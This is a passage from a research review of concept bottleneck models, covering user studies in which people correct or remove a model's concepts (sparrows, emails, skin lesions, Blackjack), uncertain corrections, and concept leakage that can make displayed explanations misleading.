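Simulated corrections assume that a person notices every wrong concept and knows its true value. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%. In both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them would raise the share of wrong sparrow concepts corrected to only about half, even though the experimenters had chosen pictures that showed every relevant feature.

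People judged sparrows more accurately when they made a change (88%) than when they didn't (79%), but there was no such gain for emails. Participants who used the feature at least once got 86% of sparrows right, significantly more than people who saw only the answer (79%). More motivated people may have been more likely to use the feature, but Bogani and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gain because they saw no comparable improvement for emails.

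Accurate corrections don't always improve the model's answer. In the skin study, Furby and colleagues found that the clinicians' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts but didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the model and the clinicians weighted the concepts differently. Nearly half of the changes looked like attempts to explore the model, since the clinicians moved a slider partway or changed the same concept repeatedly.

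People may also be unsure of a concept's right value. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, simulated users who enter a probability instead of a firm yes or no. On chest X-rays and a digit-adding task, models trained on yes-or-no labels benefited much less from uncertain corrections than from firm ones. Training on uncertain labels helped, up to a point.

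Real uncertainty is harder to represent. The confidence ratings in the bird dataset were words such as "guessing" or "probably", and Collins and colleagues found that the numbers chosen to stand for these words affect accuracy. "Probably yellow" also doesn't show how likely each of the other colours is, so the researchers asked people to label bird pictures with probabilities.

Leakage could make a score misleading when a user enters it to express doubt. In the made-up "black wings" encoder, a score of 0.6 occurred only for species A. A birdwatcher who entered 0.6 to mean "probably black" would unintentionally identify the bird as species A.

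Users can also edit the model itself instead of one prediction. In the user study for *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), participants worked through nine scenarios, each with a model that sorted pictures into five classes. They saw the ten concepts that mattered most for one class and removed any that might fail on new data. For example, a user might remove "dog" from a model that had learned to recognise bedrooms from pictures that often contained dogs. The paper reports that removing the concepts people chose worked better than removing random ones, and almost as well as retraining the model on new data. This is good evidence that people can recognise an irrelevant concept from its name. But removing "dog" would not remove information about dogs that had leaked into other concepts.

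### Wrong and leaking concepts

Furby and colleagues' other experiment is the clearest test of whether people notice wrong concepts. In it, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards from a picture. Its concepts included the value of the player's hand. Half the players had a model trained on aces and sevens that looked different from those in the game, so it misread some cards and was less accurate. These players made 65% of all changes to concepts. Players gradually stopped changing concepts that were right but kept changing those that were wrong. They could check the concepts against cards in plain view, which is much easier than checking a clinical sign in a skin image.

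The same experiment shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's opinions of an explanation. Players with the accurate model rated its explanations 0.78 out of 1 if they saw its concepts, and 0.74 if they saw only its suggested moves.

Bogani and colleagues also looked at how wrong concepts affect trust, using sparrow pictures where the model's final answer was right. Among people who couldn't change the concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 0.72, perhaps because seeing the error made them reject a right answer. People who could change the concepts showed no such effect. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), neither group's effect was significant on its own, and no picture had more than two wrong concepts. The researchers call the result exploratory.

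These studies provide no direct evidence on how well people detect faults in a model's built-in structure. None tested whether people notice a leaking concept, a wrong causal graph, or a module that does a different job from the one in its name. None compared people using a model with a complete concept list to people using the same model with an incomplete one.

The usual way of displaying concepts would make leakage hard to see. Bogani and colleagues showed each concept as a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if not, while the label predictor used a graded score. They told participants that the same boxes could lead to different answers because the strength of each concept also mattered. They trained the label predictor on true concept values, which limits leakage. But if a model did leak, different answers from the same boxes would be one of the few visible signs, and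 users given that explanation would think it harmless.
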